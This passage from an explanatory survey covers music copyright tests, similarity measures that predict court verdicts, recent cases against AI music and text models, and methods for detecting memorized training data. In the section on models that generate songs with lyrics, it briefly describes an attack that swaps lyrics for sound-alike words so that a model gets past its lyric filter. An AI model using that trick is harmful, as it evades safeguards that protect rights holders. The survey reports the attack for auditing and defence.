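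Courts have ruled both ways on passages of similar length. In Gray v. Hudson, the court denied protection to an eight-note figure because it was conventional. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Quantitative Analysis of Melodic Similarity in Music Copyright Infringement Cases* that twenty seconds of a four-minute march were enough for infringement in Hawkes & Son v. Paramount, a British case from 1934. The defendants in Selle v. Gibb won even though the melodies matched much more closely than most songs do by chance.

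A filter that blocks matches of eight consecutive notes, like the one a Music Transformer user requested, can reduce copying but can't guarantee that the output is lawful. It would also block a lot of material that nobody owns.

### British and European tests

British judges compare music by ear as well as on paper. Under a test from Francis Day & Hunter v. Bron (1963), quoted by Müllensiefen and Cason (2012) in *Singing from the same sheet*, the judge considers whether an "ordinary reasonably experienced listener" might think that one tune had come from the other. The claimant must also prove a causal link, so coincidence is a defence in Britain too.

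UK law prohibits copying the whole of a work or a "substantial part" of it. Quality matters more than quantity, and the courts consider how important the part is to the claimant's work, not to the defendant's. In 2010, an Australian court applying a similar rule found that Men at Work's "Down Under" infringed the copyright in the children's song "Kookaburra Sits in the Old Gum Tree." The flute part of "Down Under" includes two of the four bars of "Kookaburra," though these make up only a small fraction of "Down Under."

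British courts also exclude commonplace material. Müllensiefen and Cason cite a judge who refused to treat the first three notes of the minor scale as original. In a case over the theme from *Chariots of Fire*, the court found that the disputed phrase was commonplace and that Vangelis, who composed the theme, had used the phrase before the claimant wrote his song.

EU copyright law protects any part of a work that expresses its author's own intellectual creation. In the Infopaq case (2009), the Court of Justice held that even an eleven-word extract from a newspaper article could qualify. Under this rule, the length of a passage matters less than whether it reflects creative choices.

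### Matching legal questions to measurements

Several of the measurements in the earlier sections correspond roughly to a step in a legal claim:

| Legal question | Closest measurement | What the measurement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant have access to the song? | A search of the training corpus, or a membership test if the corpus is secret | The user may have supplied the song in a prompt |
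| Did the defendant copy it? | A similarity score compared with a human baseline | Drafts, testimony and other evidence of how the song came about |
| Does copyright protect the shared material? | The rarity of the shared patterns in a large collection | A rare phrase may come from an old song that anyone can use |
| Did the defendant take enough of it? | The share of the claimant's song that appears in the new one | A short hook may matter more than a long verse |
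| Would ordinary listeners notice? | A listening test that includes pairs from human music | The arguments and background that a jury hears |

Müllensiefen and Cason propose combining several of these measurements in one formula, a version of the psychologist Amos Tversky's model of similarity:

similarity = S / (S + α · C + β · D)

The program breaks each melody into short interval patterns and gives rare patterns more weight. S is the total weight of the patterns the two songs share, C is the weight of those found only in the claimant's song, and D is the weight of those found only in the defendant's.

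Suppose the shared patterns have a weight of 50, the rest of the claimant's song 50, and the rest of the defendant's much longer song 350. With α and β both set to 1, the similarity is 50/450, or 0.11. Setting β to 0 removes the defendant's additional material from the calculation, and the similarity rises to 50/100, or 0.50. This matches the British rule, since a defendant can't make a copied passage less important by adding music around it. Müllensiefen and Cason report that the claimant's perspective agreed best with court decisions.

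The weights are meant to reflect two legal ideas, that commonplace material gets little protection and that a reasonably experienced listener knows which phrases are common. The weights come from about 14,000 pop songs, so they represent a pop listener's experience and could give misleading results for folk tunes or string quartets.

Courts consider some questions that a similarity score can't answer, such as who owns a song, whether its copyright has expired and whether the defendant had a licence. In the US, a defendant can also argue fair use, which depends partly on whether the copy harms the market for the original. If a generative model made the copy, the court also has to decide whether the developer or the user is responsible.

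### Predicting verdicts

Müllensiefen and Pendzich tested how well similarity measures predict court decisions in 20 US cases about melody. They compared standard edit distances and pattern counts with measures that account for how common each pattern is in pop music. The best measures used Tversky's model and matched 18 of the 20 decisions.

Savage, Cronin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Music Copyright Infringement*, tried a simpler method on the same cases, adapted from software that compares DNA sequences. A program moves both melodies to the same key, ignores rhythm, and aligns the notes. The result is the percent melodic identity, or PMI:

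PMI = 100 × (number of identical notes) / (average length of the two melodies)

The "Ode to Joy" phrase with one wrong note has a PMI of 100 × 14/15, or 93%. With a threshold of 50%, PMI matched 16 of the 20 decisions.

The group then added Japanese cases in *Perceptual Vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement* (2020), which covered 17 disputes. The 2023 study by Yuan and colleagues expanded the set to 40 cases from seven jurisdictions, decided between 1915 and 2018, and included disputes about lyrics, rhythm and sound. Courts found infringement in 18 of the 40 cases, by the researchers' count.

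Park and colleagues used a program that divides melodies into word-like units, learned from more than 18,000 Dutch melodies. A network represents each unit as a list of numbers, and the program takes a weighted average of the lists for each song and compares the two averages.

The table also shows how many decisions a program would match if it always gave the more common answer:

| Study | Cases | Method | Decisions matched | Always giving the more common answer |
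|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müllensiefen and Pendzich | 20 | Weighted patterns | 90% | 65% |
| Savage and colleagues | 20 | PMI | 80% | 65% |
| *Perceptual Vs. Automated Judgements* | 17 | PMI | 71% | 53% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 40 | PMI | 75% | 55% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 40 | Musly, which compares the sound of recordings | 68% | 55% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 40 | Listeners' similarity ratings of recordings | 83% | 55% |
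| Park and colleagues | 17 | Word-like units | 94% | 53% |
| Park and colleagues | 39 | Word-like units | 79% | 54% |

All the methods did better than always giving the same answer, but the samples are small. With 18 correct answers out of 20, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The listeners' advantage over PMI in the 40-case study comes from only three cases.

The percentages are also probably too high. Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) explain in their slides that they measured accuracy at the best threshold for the cases they were testing, and Yuan and colleagues chose their thresholds the same way. A threshold chosen in advance would usually be less accurate on new cases.

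This problem is greater for Park and colleagues, who also chose the best settings for each group of cases. They describe vocabularies, musical features and weights that can be combined in at least 120 ways, not counting their different ways of rescaling the results. With so many options and only 17 cases, some settings would probably score well by luck. They collected 116 cases and analysed 108 of them, including some settlements. The program's results matched the outcomes of the 108 cases less well than the outcomes in the smaller groups, which researchers had often chosen because melody was central to the dispute.

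### Why the measures and the courts disagree

Many of the mistakes have a legal explanation. Savage and colleagues found that PMI failed in Selle v. Gibb, where the melodies were close but the claimant couldn't prove access. It also failed in a case against John Fogerty, whose former publisher accused him of copying a song he had written himself. In a third case, the defendant's lyrics were very similar to the original's. Better melody matching would not correct these errors, because the decisions depended on other facts.

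In the study by Yuan and colleagues, 28 people heard excerpts from the recordings, and 23 others heard only the melodies or read only the lyrics. Both groups rated how similar each pair was, then said whether they thought the later song infringed. Their answers about infringement matched the courts' decisions only 57.9% of the time for recordings, 57.5% for melodies and 51.5% for lyrics.

The listeners could rank the cases reasonably well but were more reluctant than the courts to find infringement, so their similarity ratings predicted the decisions better than their direct answers about infringement. The 83% figure comes from averaging the ratings for each case and choosing the best threshold.

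Yuan and colleagues had expected people to do better with the melody alone, because courts have traditionally emphasized melody, but people did slightly better with the full recordings. *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?*, an article on the music analysis site Musicologize, argues that a melody is less informative without its harmony. That may partly explain the result. The recordings also included lyrics and instruments, which could affect a court's decision.

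Listeners and software can differ widely, as they did in the Harrison case. More than half of the notes in the two melodies are identical, and the judge considered them the same song, but listeners rated the recordings' similarity below 2 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, possibly because the arrangements sound quite different. In Vargas v. Pfizer, by contrast, two drum patterns were nearly identical, but the judge dismissed the case because the pattern was so common that the defendant could have created it independently.

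Most participants were Chinese speakers with little musical training, but 30 of the 40 cases came from the US, so an American jury might respond differently.

### The bias in litigated cases

Lawsuits are expensive, so people usually settle or drop a dispute when the outcome is obvious. The cases that courts decide are therefore unusually difficult, as Yuan and colleagues point out.

In one of their 40 cases, the Japanese songwriter Yamato Mori supplied the song "M.A.K.E." in 2018, with a melody identical to that of "Hachigatsu no Rainy," by Harumaki Gohan. According to Shuyu Wang's comment on the dispute, it never went to court because Mori's publisher admitted the copying and apologized within a week of the song's debut. Yuan and colleagues included it as infringement, but most settlements involve no such admission and never appear in this kind of data.

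Similarity measures probably look less accurate in studies of court decisions than they would across all disputes, because the obvious disputes are missing. Suppose four in five disputes are obvious and only the difficult ones are decided in court. A program that judges every obvious dispute and 75% of the difficult ones correctly would be 95% accurate overall, but only 75% accurate on the court decisions. In an earlier test, listeners were nearly always right about randomly paired songs, which suggests that obvious non-matches are easy to judge.

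Yuan and colleagues also left out disputes over whether copyright protected the shared material at all, which makes their results look better. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the measures would work in cases like Gray v. Hudson, where the outcome depended on the shared material being commonplace. Whether shared material is protected may be the most important question for generated music, since models produce so many stock phrases.

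An auditor also shouldn't adopt a threshold from these studies. The best PMI threshold for the 40 cases, 44.6%, flagged 14 of the 18 infringing songs but also 6 of the 22 that courts had cleared. The first phrases of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" and the "Ode to Joy" share seven notes in the same order if the program can insert gaps freely. Their PMI would then be 7/14.5, or 48%, which is above the threshold. The actual program penalizes gaps and might give a lower score, but short unrelated melodies can still come close to the threshold.

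An audit makes this problem worse because it keeps the closest match among thousands of pieces, whereas a court compares one pair of songs that someone has already picked out.

The retrieval tests of BMM-Det and SSIMuse measured whether a program could find the known source of a piece, not whether a court would rule the copying unlawful.

### Copies inside a model

Courts have also begun to decide whether a model's parameters can themselves be an illegal copy. Three decisions address the question for different kinds of material:

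| Case | Material | Did the court treat the model as containing copies? |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | Lyrics of nine songs | Yes |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI, London, November 2025 | Photographs | No |
| GEMA v. Suno, Munich, July 2026 | Music of five songs and the refrain of a sixth | Yes |

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI. The court held that both storing lyrics in a language model's parameters and reproducing them in its output infringed copyright, according to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the decision covers only the nine lyrics in the case. The decision does not directly address melodies. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's appeal was pending in August 2026.

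The London case was about Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty Images dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the UK. The High Court still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge decided it wasn't, because its parameters didn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs. She later allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

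The Suno decision is the most relevant to musical notes. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) explains that although Suno generates audio, the dispute concerned the compositions, not the lyrics. The songs included "Daddy Cool," "Rasputin," "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5." Suno accepted that it had trained on them, so GEMA didn't have to prove access with a membership test.

GEMA gave the model each song's title and lyrics and a description of the style. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the prompts specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, and that GEMA repeated them between four and 176 times, depending on the song. The court found the outputs substantially similar to the originals. It ruled out chance because the matches were so long and complex, and inferred that the model had memorized the songs.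 The judges carried out their own musicological analysis, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

Suno argued that its parameters hold only general patterns and that GEMA's narrow prompts had caused the similarity. The court answered that a model can contain a copy of a work without storing it as a separate file, as long as technical means can make the work perceptible again. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG images and MP3 recordings, which also discard some information.

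The number of attempts doesn't seriously weaken the inference of memorization if the matches were long. Suppose that each further note of a melody has a 30% chance of matching by coincidence, the more cautious of the two assumptions used earlier. The chance that five more notes all match is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, which more than offsets the greater chance of a coincidental match in 176 attempts.

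A better objection is that the prompts contained the lyrics. Lyrics fix the number of syllables and influence the stresses, so they can lead a model to a similar rhythm even if it has never encountered the tune, but they influence the pitches much less. As with YuE, prompting the model with the lyrics of unseen songs would measure this effect. Morrison Foerster expects the court's view of the prompts to be a focus of any appeal.

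A court needs only one infringing output, but an auditor also needs to know how often copying occurs. One copy in four attempts and one in 176 could lead to the same legal finding, even though the risk to an ordinary user would be very different. An audit should therefore report every attempt, including those that produced nothing similar.

The Munich court (LG München I, 2026) held Suno, not its users, responsible for the outputs because Suno had chosen the training data and built the model. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining. The court accepted that this exception can cover the preparation of training material, but held that it doesn't cover songs that remain in the model. It set a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach of its orders.

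The decision wasn't final when issued. Bristows notes that the EU's Court of Justice is also considering a case about memorization, brought by a Hungarian publisher against Google. A ruling there could settle the question for courts across the EU. The British and German decisions conflict on whether a model can contain copies, but they also involved different laws, models and evidence. Getty didn't establish that Stable Diffusion had stored particular photographs, while GEMA relied on outputs that closely matched particular songs.

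Evidence of copied output also affected the Munich court's view of US law. Suno had trained its models in the United States, so the court considered US fair use and decided that it didn't protect the training. The court distinguished Suno's case from Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, in which authors hadn't shown that the models' outputs closely reproduced their books. This reading doesn't bind American courts, and US cases about music were still in progress in August 2026.

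Those cases also involve different rights. In Concord v. Anthropic, music publishers argue that the company's language models memorized their lyrics, while Universal and Sony are suing Suno over recordings. US copyright in a recording covers only the recorded sounds, so a new performance that imitates them doesn't infringe that right, however close the notes are. Matching notes could support a claim about the composition, but a claim about the recording needs evidence from the audio.

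## How audits of music compare with audits of text and audio models

Developers of text and audio models also need to know how often the output repeats the training data, and they use many of the same methods. How well those methods work depends on the material, which differs in several ways:

| | Symbolic music | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 128 MIDI pitches, and even fewer common intervals | Tens of thousands of tokens | Tokens that encode the sound of a performance |
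| Changes a program can undo | New key, new tempo | Capital letters, spacing | Moderate shifts in pitch or speed |
| Changes it can't fully undo | Ornament, variation | Paraphrase, translation | New performance, new instruments |
| Repetition within a piece | Heavy | Usually light | Heavy |
| Commonplace material | Scales, cadences, stock phrases | Idioms, software licences, web templates | The same as in symbolic music, plus drum loops |

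The small alphabet is one reason short matches in music are weak evidence. A melody that never leaps more than an octave uses 25 intervals, so five notes in a row can form only 25⁴ = 390,625 patterns. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, five tokens in a row can form about 3 × 10²³ sequences, and even the largest text corpus contains almost none of them. By this calculation, five matching tokens would be much stronger evidence than five matching notes, but writers reuse phrases, so the real difference is smaller.

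### N-gram membership in text

To find out whether a text was in the training data, an auditor first needs a rule for what counts as being in it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, examine the usual rule. They presented the work at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Under this rule, a text x is a member of a dataset D if:

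n-grams(x) and n-grams(D) have at least one element in common

An n-gram overlap rule flags a melody if it shares a run of at least n notes with the corpus. Developers use similar rules to check whether a model has already seen its test questions. The threshold was a shared string of 50 characters for GPT-4 and eight tokens for Llama 3.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule by deleting training data. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document. In 151,598 cases, the model reproduced the next 25 tokens exactly. The researchers deleted these 50-token passages wherever they occurred and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of them.

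The researchers found a near-duplicate in the data for every surviving passage they looked up. Some of the passages came from web templates, such as surname-history pages that repeat the same sentences with a different name each time. Removing everything that shared even five consecutive tokens with the listed passages cut the figure to about 1%, but it also removed 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% when only the exact passages were deleted. Matching on long n-grams therefore misses near-copies, while matching on short ones flags almost a third of the data as related to the list.

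Some of the passages that survived the strictest deletion were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A model can continue these without having memorized them, just as it can continue a scale. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion experiment on another language model, OLMo 2, and found that many of the memorized passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which is the closest equivalent in text to a stock cadence in music.

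Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn a text from data that contains none of its n-grams. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen, made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, and continued training on them. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. Because each copy was damaged in different places, even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, then wrote out the original. Splitting a text into short chunks surrounded by random tokens worked much less well.

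Nobody appears to have run this experiment on music, but folk collections offer similar conditions, since they often contain many settings of one tune with different notes changed in each. A model might combine these settings into a version that no file contains. An exact search could miss the copy, and if half its notes differed from each setting, edit similarity would be about 0.5, not far above the 0.33 between "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" and the "Ode to Joy."

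Altered copies also strengthen memorization in text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) inserted test passages into training data and measured how well a membership test could detect them. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90. When the copies differed in about a third of their tokens, the AUC fell to 0.68, still higher than the 0.59 for one exact copy. If music models behave the same way, removing identical MIDI files will leave much of the memorization caused by copies in place.

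Liu and colleagues think the definition fails because it ignores information that enters training in other ways, including through data preparation. They don't think a better distance measure would be enough to repair it. In music, for example, the original files don't show a developer's decision to transpose the training pieces.

### Transposition, paraphrase and variation

In the conference slides *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) asks how a search should treat paraphrases, changes of case and translations into Chinese. Some of these changes cause much more trouble than others.

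Randomly capitalizing letters in a text resembles transposing a melody, since it alters nearly every token, as a new key alters every MIDI pitch. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, models trained on such texts could reproduce the words, sometimes with odd capitals. A program can find these copies by converting both texts to lower case, as it can find a transposed melody by converting both melodies to intervals.

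An auditor could also try every key and tempo, since twelve keys and five tempos give only 60 versions of a phrase. Ornaments give far more versions. For example, the "Ode to Joy" phrase has 14 gaps between its fifteen notes. If a musician can leave each gap empty or add one of the seven notes of the scale, there are 8¹⁴, or about 4.4 trillion, versions.

An alignment program doesn't have to list every version of a phrase with added notes, because its table covers every possible insertion. But the auditor still has to make a musical judgment about how many added notes turn the phrase into a different tune.

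Paraphrased text is even harder to detect than an ornamented melody. The melody usually keeps the original notes in order, but a paraphrase may keep hardly any of the original words, which leaves an alignment program with little to match. The closest musical equivalent is a variation that keeps only the harmony of its theme. A neural network could compare the meanings of two passages, but Liu thinks this would take too much computation for trillions of tokens.

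Models that generate songs with lyrics have the problems of both text and music models. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* describes attacks that replace the lyrics of a known song with different words that sound like the originals. The new words get past the lyric filter, but the model can still reproduce the song because it has linked the sounds of the words to the music.

### Resynthesized copies

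Comparing audio tokens can miss even an exact copy of a melody. Many audio models use tokens that encode timbre as well as notes, so the same tune on another instrument produces different tokens. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* tried two token tests from earlier audits on its 171 flagged stems, 32 of which listeners had confirmed as memorized. The stricter test, which requires 80% of the coarsest tokens to match, flagged four stems, all unrelated to their matches. The other flagged one confirmed case and 33 unrelated stems. CLEWS, a neural network trained to recognize different versions of a composition, found 22 of the 32 confirmed cases.

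Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues tested CLEWS on a harder task in *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem* (2026). Their benchmark, COPYCAT, starts from 70 real plagiarism allegations with notes on where the similar passages occur. They cut 20-second excerpts around these passages and had three models make new versions. MusicGen followed the pitches of the excerpt, AudioLDM 2 used its overall sound, and MGE-LDM kept one part, such as the bass or drums, and replaced the rest. The researchers put the original vocals back into these versions, then changed the pitch by two or four semitones or the speed by up to 10%.

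The benchmark has 350,654 pairs, of which 113,690 are copies. Many of the other pairs are difficult on purpose, because the researchers selected unrelated excerpts that CLEWS placed close together. They scored each method by F0.5, which combines precision P (the share of flagged pairs that are copies) and recall R (the share of copies found) and gives more weight to precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R / (0.25 · P + R)

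The simplest method measures the distance between the lists of numbers that CLEWS produces for two excerpts and flags the pair if the distance is below a threshold. This scored 0.612. The researchers then trained a classifier on the difference in each position of the lists, using the 512 positions that varied most along with 24 summary features, and the score rose to 0.803. These are the shares of copies that each method found:

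| Type of copy | Single threshold | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original with changed pitch or speed | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Human plagiarism | 30.6% | 86.5% |
| Human plagiarism with changed pitch or speed | 27.4% | 83.1% |
| Resynthesized by a model | 15.0% | 56.5% |
| Resynthesized, with changed pitch or speed | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| All copies | 26.0% | 67.7% |

The distance threshold works well for simple pitch and speed changes but fails after resynthesis. The resynthesized versions from MusicGen and AudioLDM 2 were already almost as far from the original as the measure allows, so further pitch changes hardly affected the distance. The pattern of differences still contained some evidence of the source, but this is lost when the differences are reduced to a single distance.

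The classifier scores higher than the threshold, but the reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly flags about 6% of unrelated pairs, compared with the threshold's 1%. In an audit of 10,000 pairs with ten real copies, the classifier would find about seven copies and raise some 600 false alarms, while the threshold would find two or three and raise about 100. Ordinary pairs are easier to classify than COPYCAT's, so a real audit should produce fewer false alarms. Koutsikos and colleagues recommend the method for choosing cases for experts to review.

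A classifier can also score well without comparing any music. An early version used five indicators of whether the excerpts contained singing, which revealed how the researchers had made each pair. Using those indicators alone gave a score of 0.836, higher than the final system's. Koutsikos and colleagues removed the indicators, but subtler clues may remain. They tested the classifier on songs it hadn't trained on, but the same three models had made the copies in the training and test sets, so the result may not hold for other generators.

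The labels are uncertain too. The researchers count every resynthesized version as a copy because of how they made it, even an instrumental passage that keeps only the original drums. Listeners might not call some of these versions copies, and the classifier would be right not to flag those.

### MelodySim

*MelodySim* (Lu, Geist and colleagues, 2025) uses symbolic music to train an audio detector. The researchers made three altered versions of each of 1,568 MIDI files, for a total of 6,272 files including the originals. A program identified the melody track and protected it from removal. It then changed instruments, removed other tracks, split long notes in two, rearranged chords and broke some chords into separate notes. After converting the files to audio, the researchers shifted the pitch by up to four semitones and the speed by up to 10%.

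Because they made most of the changes in MIDI, the researchers knew which notes had changed, which would be difficult with recordings. They cut the audio into ten-second segments and trained a network on groups of three: a segment a, the same segment p from another version, and a segment n from a different song. The training error is:

error = max[ d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 1, 0 ]

Here d is the distance between the network's descriptions of two segments. The error reaches zero when the unrelated segment is at least one unit further away than the matching one. To compare whole songs, the program checks every pair of segments and flags the songs if more than 20% of the segments in each have a match in the other.

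On 546 matching pairs and 546 unrelated ones, the program was right 97% of the time. It found essentially all the matching pairs, but one in seven of those was a file paired with itself. It also wrongly flagged about 6% of the unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing a new song with 1,000 unrelated songs would produce about 60 false alarms.

The detector may not rely mainly on melody. Twelve listeners rated the similarity of matching pairs at 4.53 out of 7 for melody and 3.94 for other aspects of the music, compared with 2.27 for those other aspects in unrelated pairs. The network could therefore use similarity in chords and texture. Lu and colleagues noticed that it seemed sensitive to texture. They didn't test it on real plagiarism cases. The altered versions also leave the melody largely intact, so the 97% result is weak evidence of how well the detector handles ornamented copies.

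A test with real disputes and remakes gave much lower scores. *Music Plagiarism Detection* (2026), which introduced the song pairs behind COPYCAT, tested how well programs find the exact passage that matches a query. With an average of 149 passages to search, a neural network that analyses audio put a correct passage in its top ten 51% of the time. With 24,843 passages, this fell to 7.9%. A method that first transcribes the audio into notes and chords scored 29.6% in the smaller search and 15.4% in the larger one. Converting audio to symbols seems to help in a large collection, though it still missed most of the matches.

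### Audits published by audio developers

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* lists six earlier audio systems whose developers reported a check for memorization:

| System | Method | Compared with other training pieces? |
|---|---|---|
| Jukebox | Listening to continuations | No |
| MusicLM | Matching audio tokens, with a threshold set on unrelated pairs | No |
| MusicGen | Matching at least 80% of audio tokens | No |
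| Stable Audio 2 | Search with CLAP, then listening | Yes |
| Stable Audio Open | Search with CLAP, then listening | Yes |
| YuE | Similarity scores from a cover-song network | Yes, with a sample |

For the first three, the developers gave the model part of a training piece and checked whether it continued with the original. This test can't reveal copying from any other piece. CLAP searches do cover other pieces, but CLAP responds mostly to timbre, which explains its poor results in the *Tracing Inputs* audit.

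*YuE* used a network better suited to melody, but its summary of the similarity scores could hide extensive copying. The researchers compared 1,200 generated songs with 1,200 training songs and examined the top 1% of scores. If they compared every combination, as their description indicates, the top 1% contained 14,400 of 1.44 million scores. Even if every generated song had copied the training song used as its prompt, those 1,200 pairs would make up only 8% of the scores examined and would hardly change the median. The scores were low relative to those for cover songs, but this is weaker evidence against copying than it first appears. Reporting each generated song's score against its prompt would have been more informative.

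Outsiders often can't fill these gaps because they don't have the training data. In the comparison tables of *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, 43 of 105 entries list only data that is undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web.

### Which lessons apply outside music

COPYCAT directly supports one lesson from music, that an audit should state which changes it allows and report results for each one separately. The threshold found nearly all of the pitch-shifted originals but missed nearly all of the resynthesized copies, a difference that its overall recall of 26% does not show. Text auditors could likewise report results separately for changes of case, near-duplicates and paraphrases.

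Comparing models with people is also useful for text. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots ordinary writing tasks and measured how much of each answer consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appear on the web. The average was between 7% and 15%, depending on the model. Human texts for the same kinds of task had a median of zero, so the models' overlap wasn't just a normal feature of English.

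Movie reviews written by people had an average overlap of more than 7% because some reviewers had plagiarized, although the median was zero. Duplicate files similarly distort musical baselines. In both fields, auditors should inspect the human works with the highest overlap before treating the average as normal.

Aerni and colleagues also show why an audit should report the worst cases. About 2.5% of the generated texts contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters. Asking the models to be more creative reduced the average overlap but didn't prevent occasional long copies, so reporting only the average would have overstated how well this worked.

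The size of the human baseline in music probably doesn't carry over to text. More than a quarter of the held-out Irish melodies described earlier were very similar to a training tune, while most people's answers to the writing tasks contained no 50-character match. A moderately long match is therefore more suspicious in ordinary prose than in a folk tune. Legal forms and software licences may be closer to folk music in this respect.

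Repetition within a piece also matters less in most prose than in music. Aerni and colleagues subtract any text that the answer shares with the prompt, so that repeating a quotation from the question doesn't count as copying. Music auditors could make the same correction, but they would have to look for the prompt's phrases in every key and account for phrases that the model repeats from its own output.

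Some methods work because many symbolic models have small, public training sets. A laptop can search the whole folk-rnn corpus, and researchers can retrain a small model without a particular tune. Aerni and colleagues didn't know what the chatbots were trained on and had to use ten terabytes of web pages instead, so their figures miss anything copied from private sources or newer pages. Without the training data, an auditor can prove that particular copies exist but can't put an upper limit on their number.
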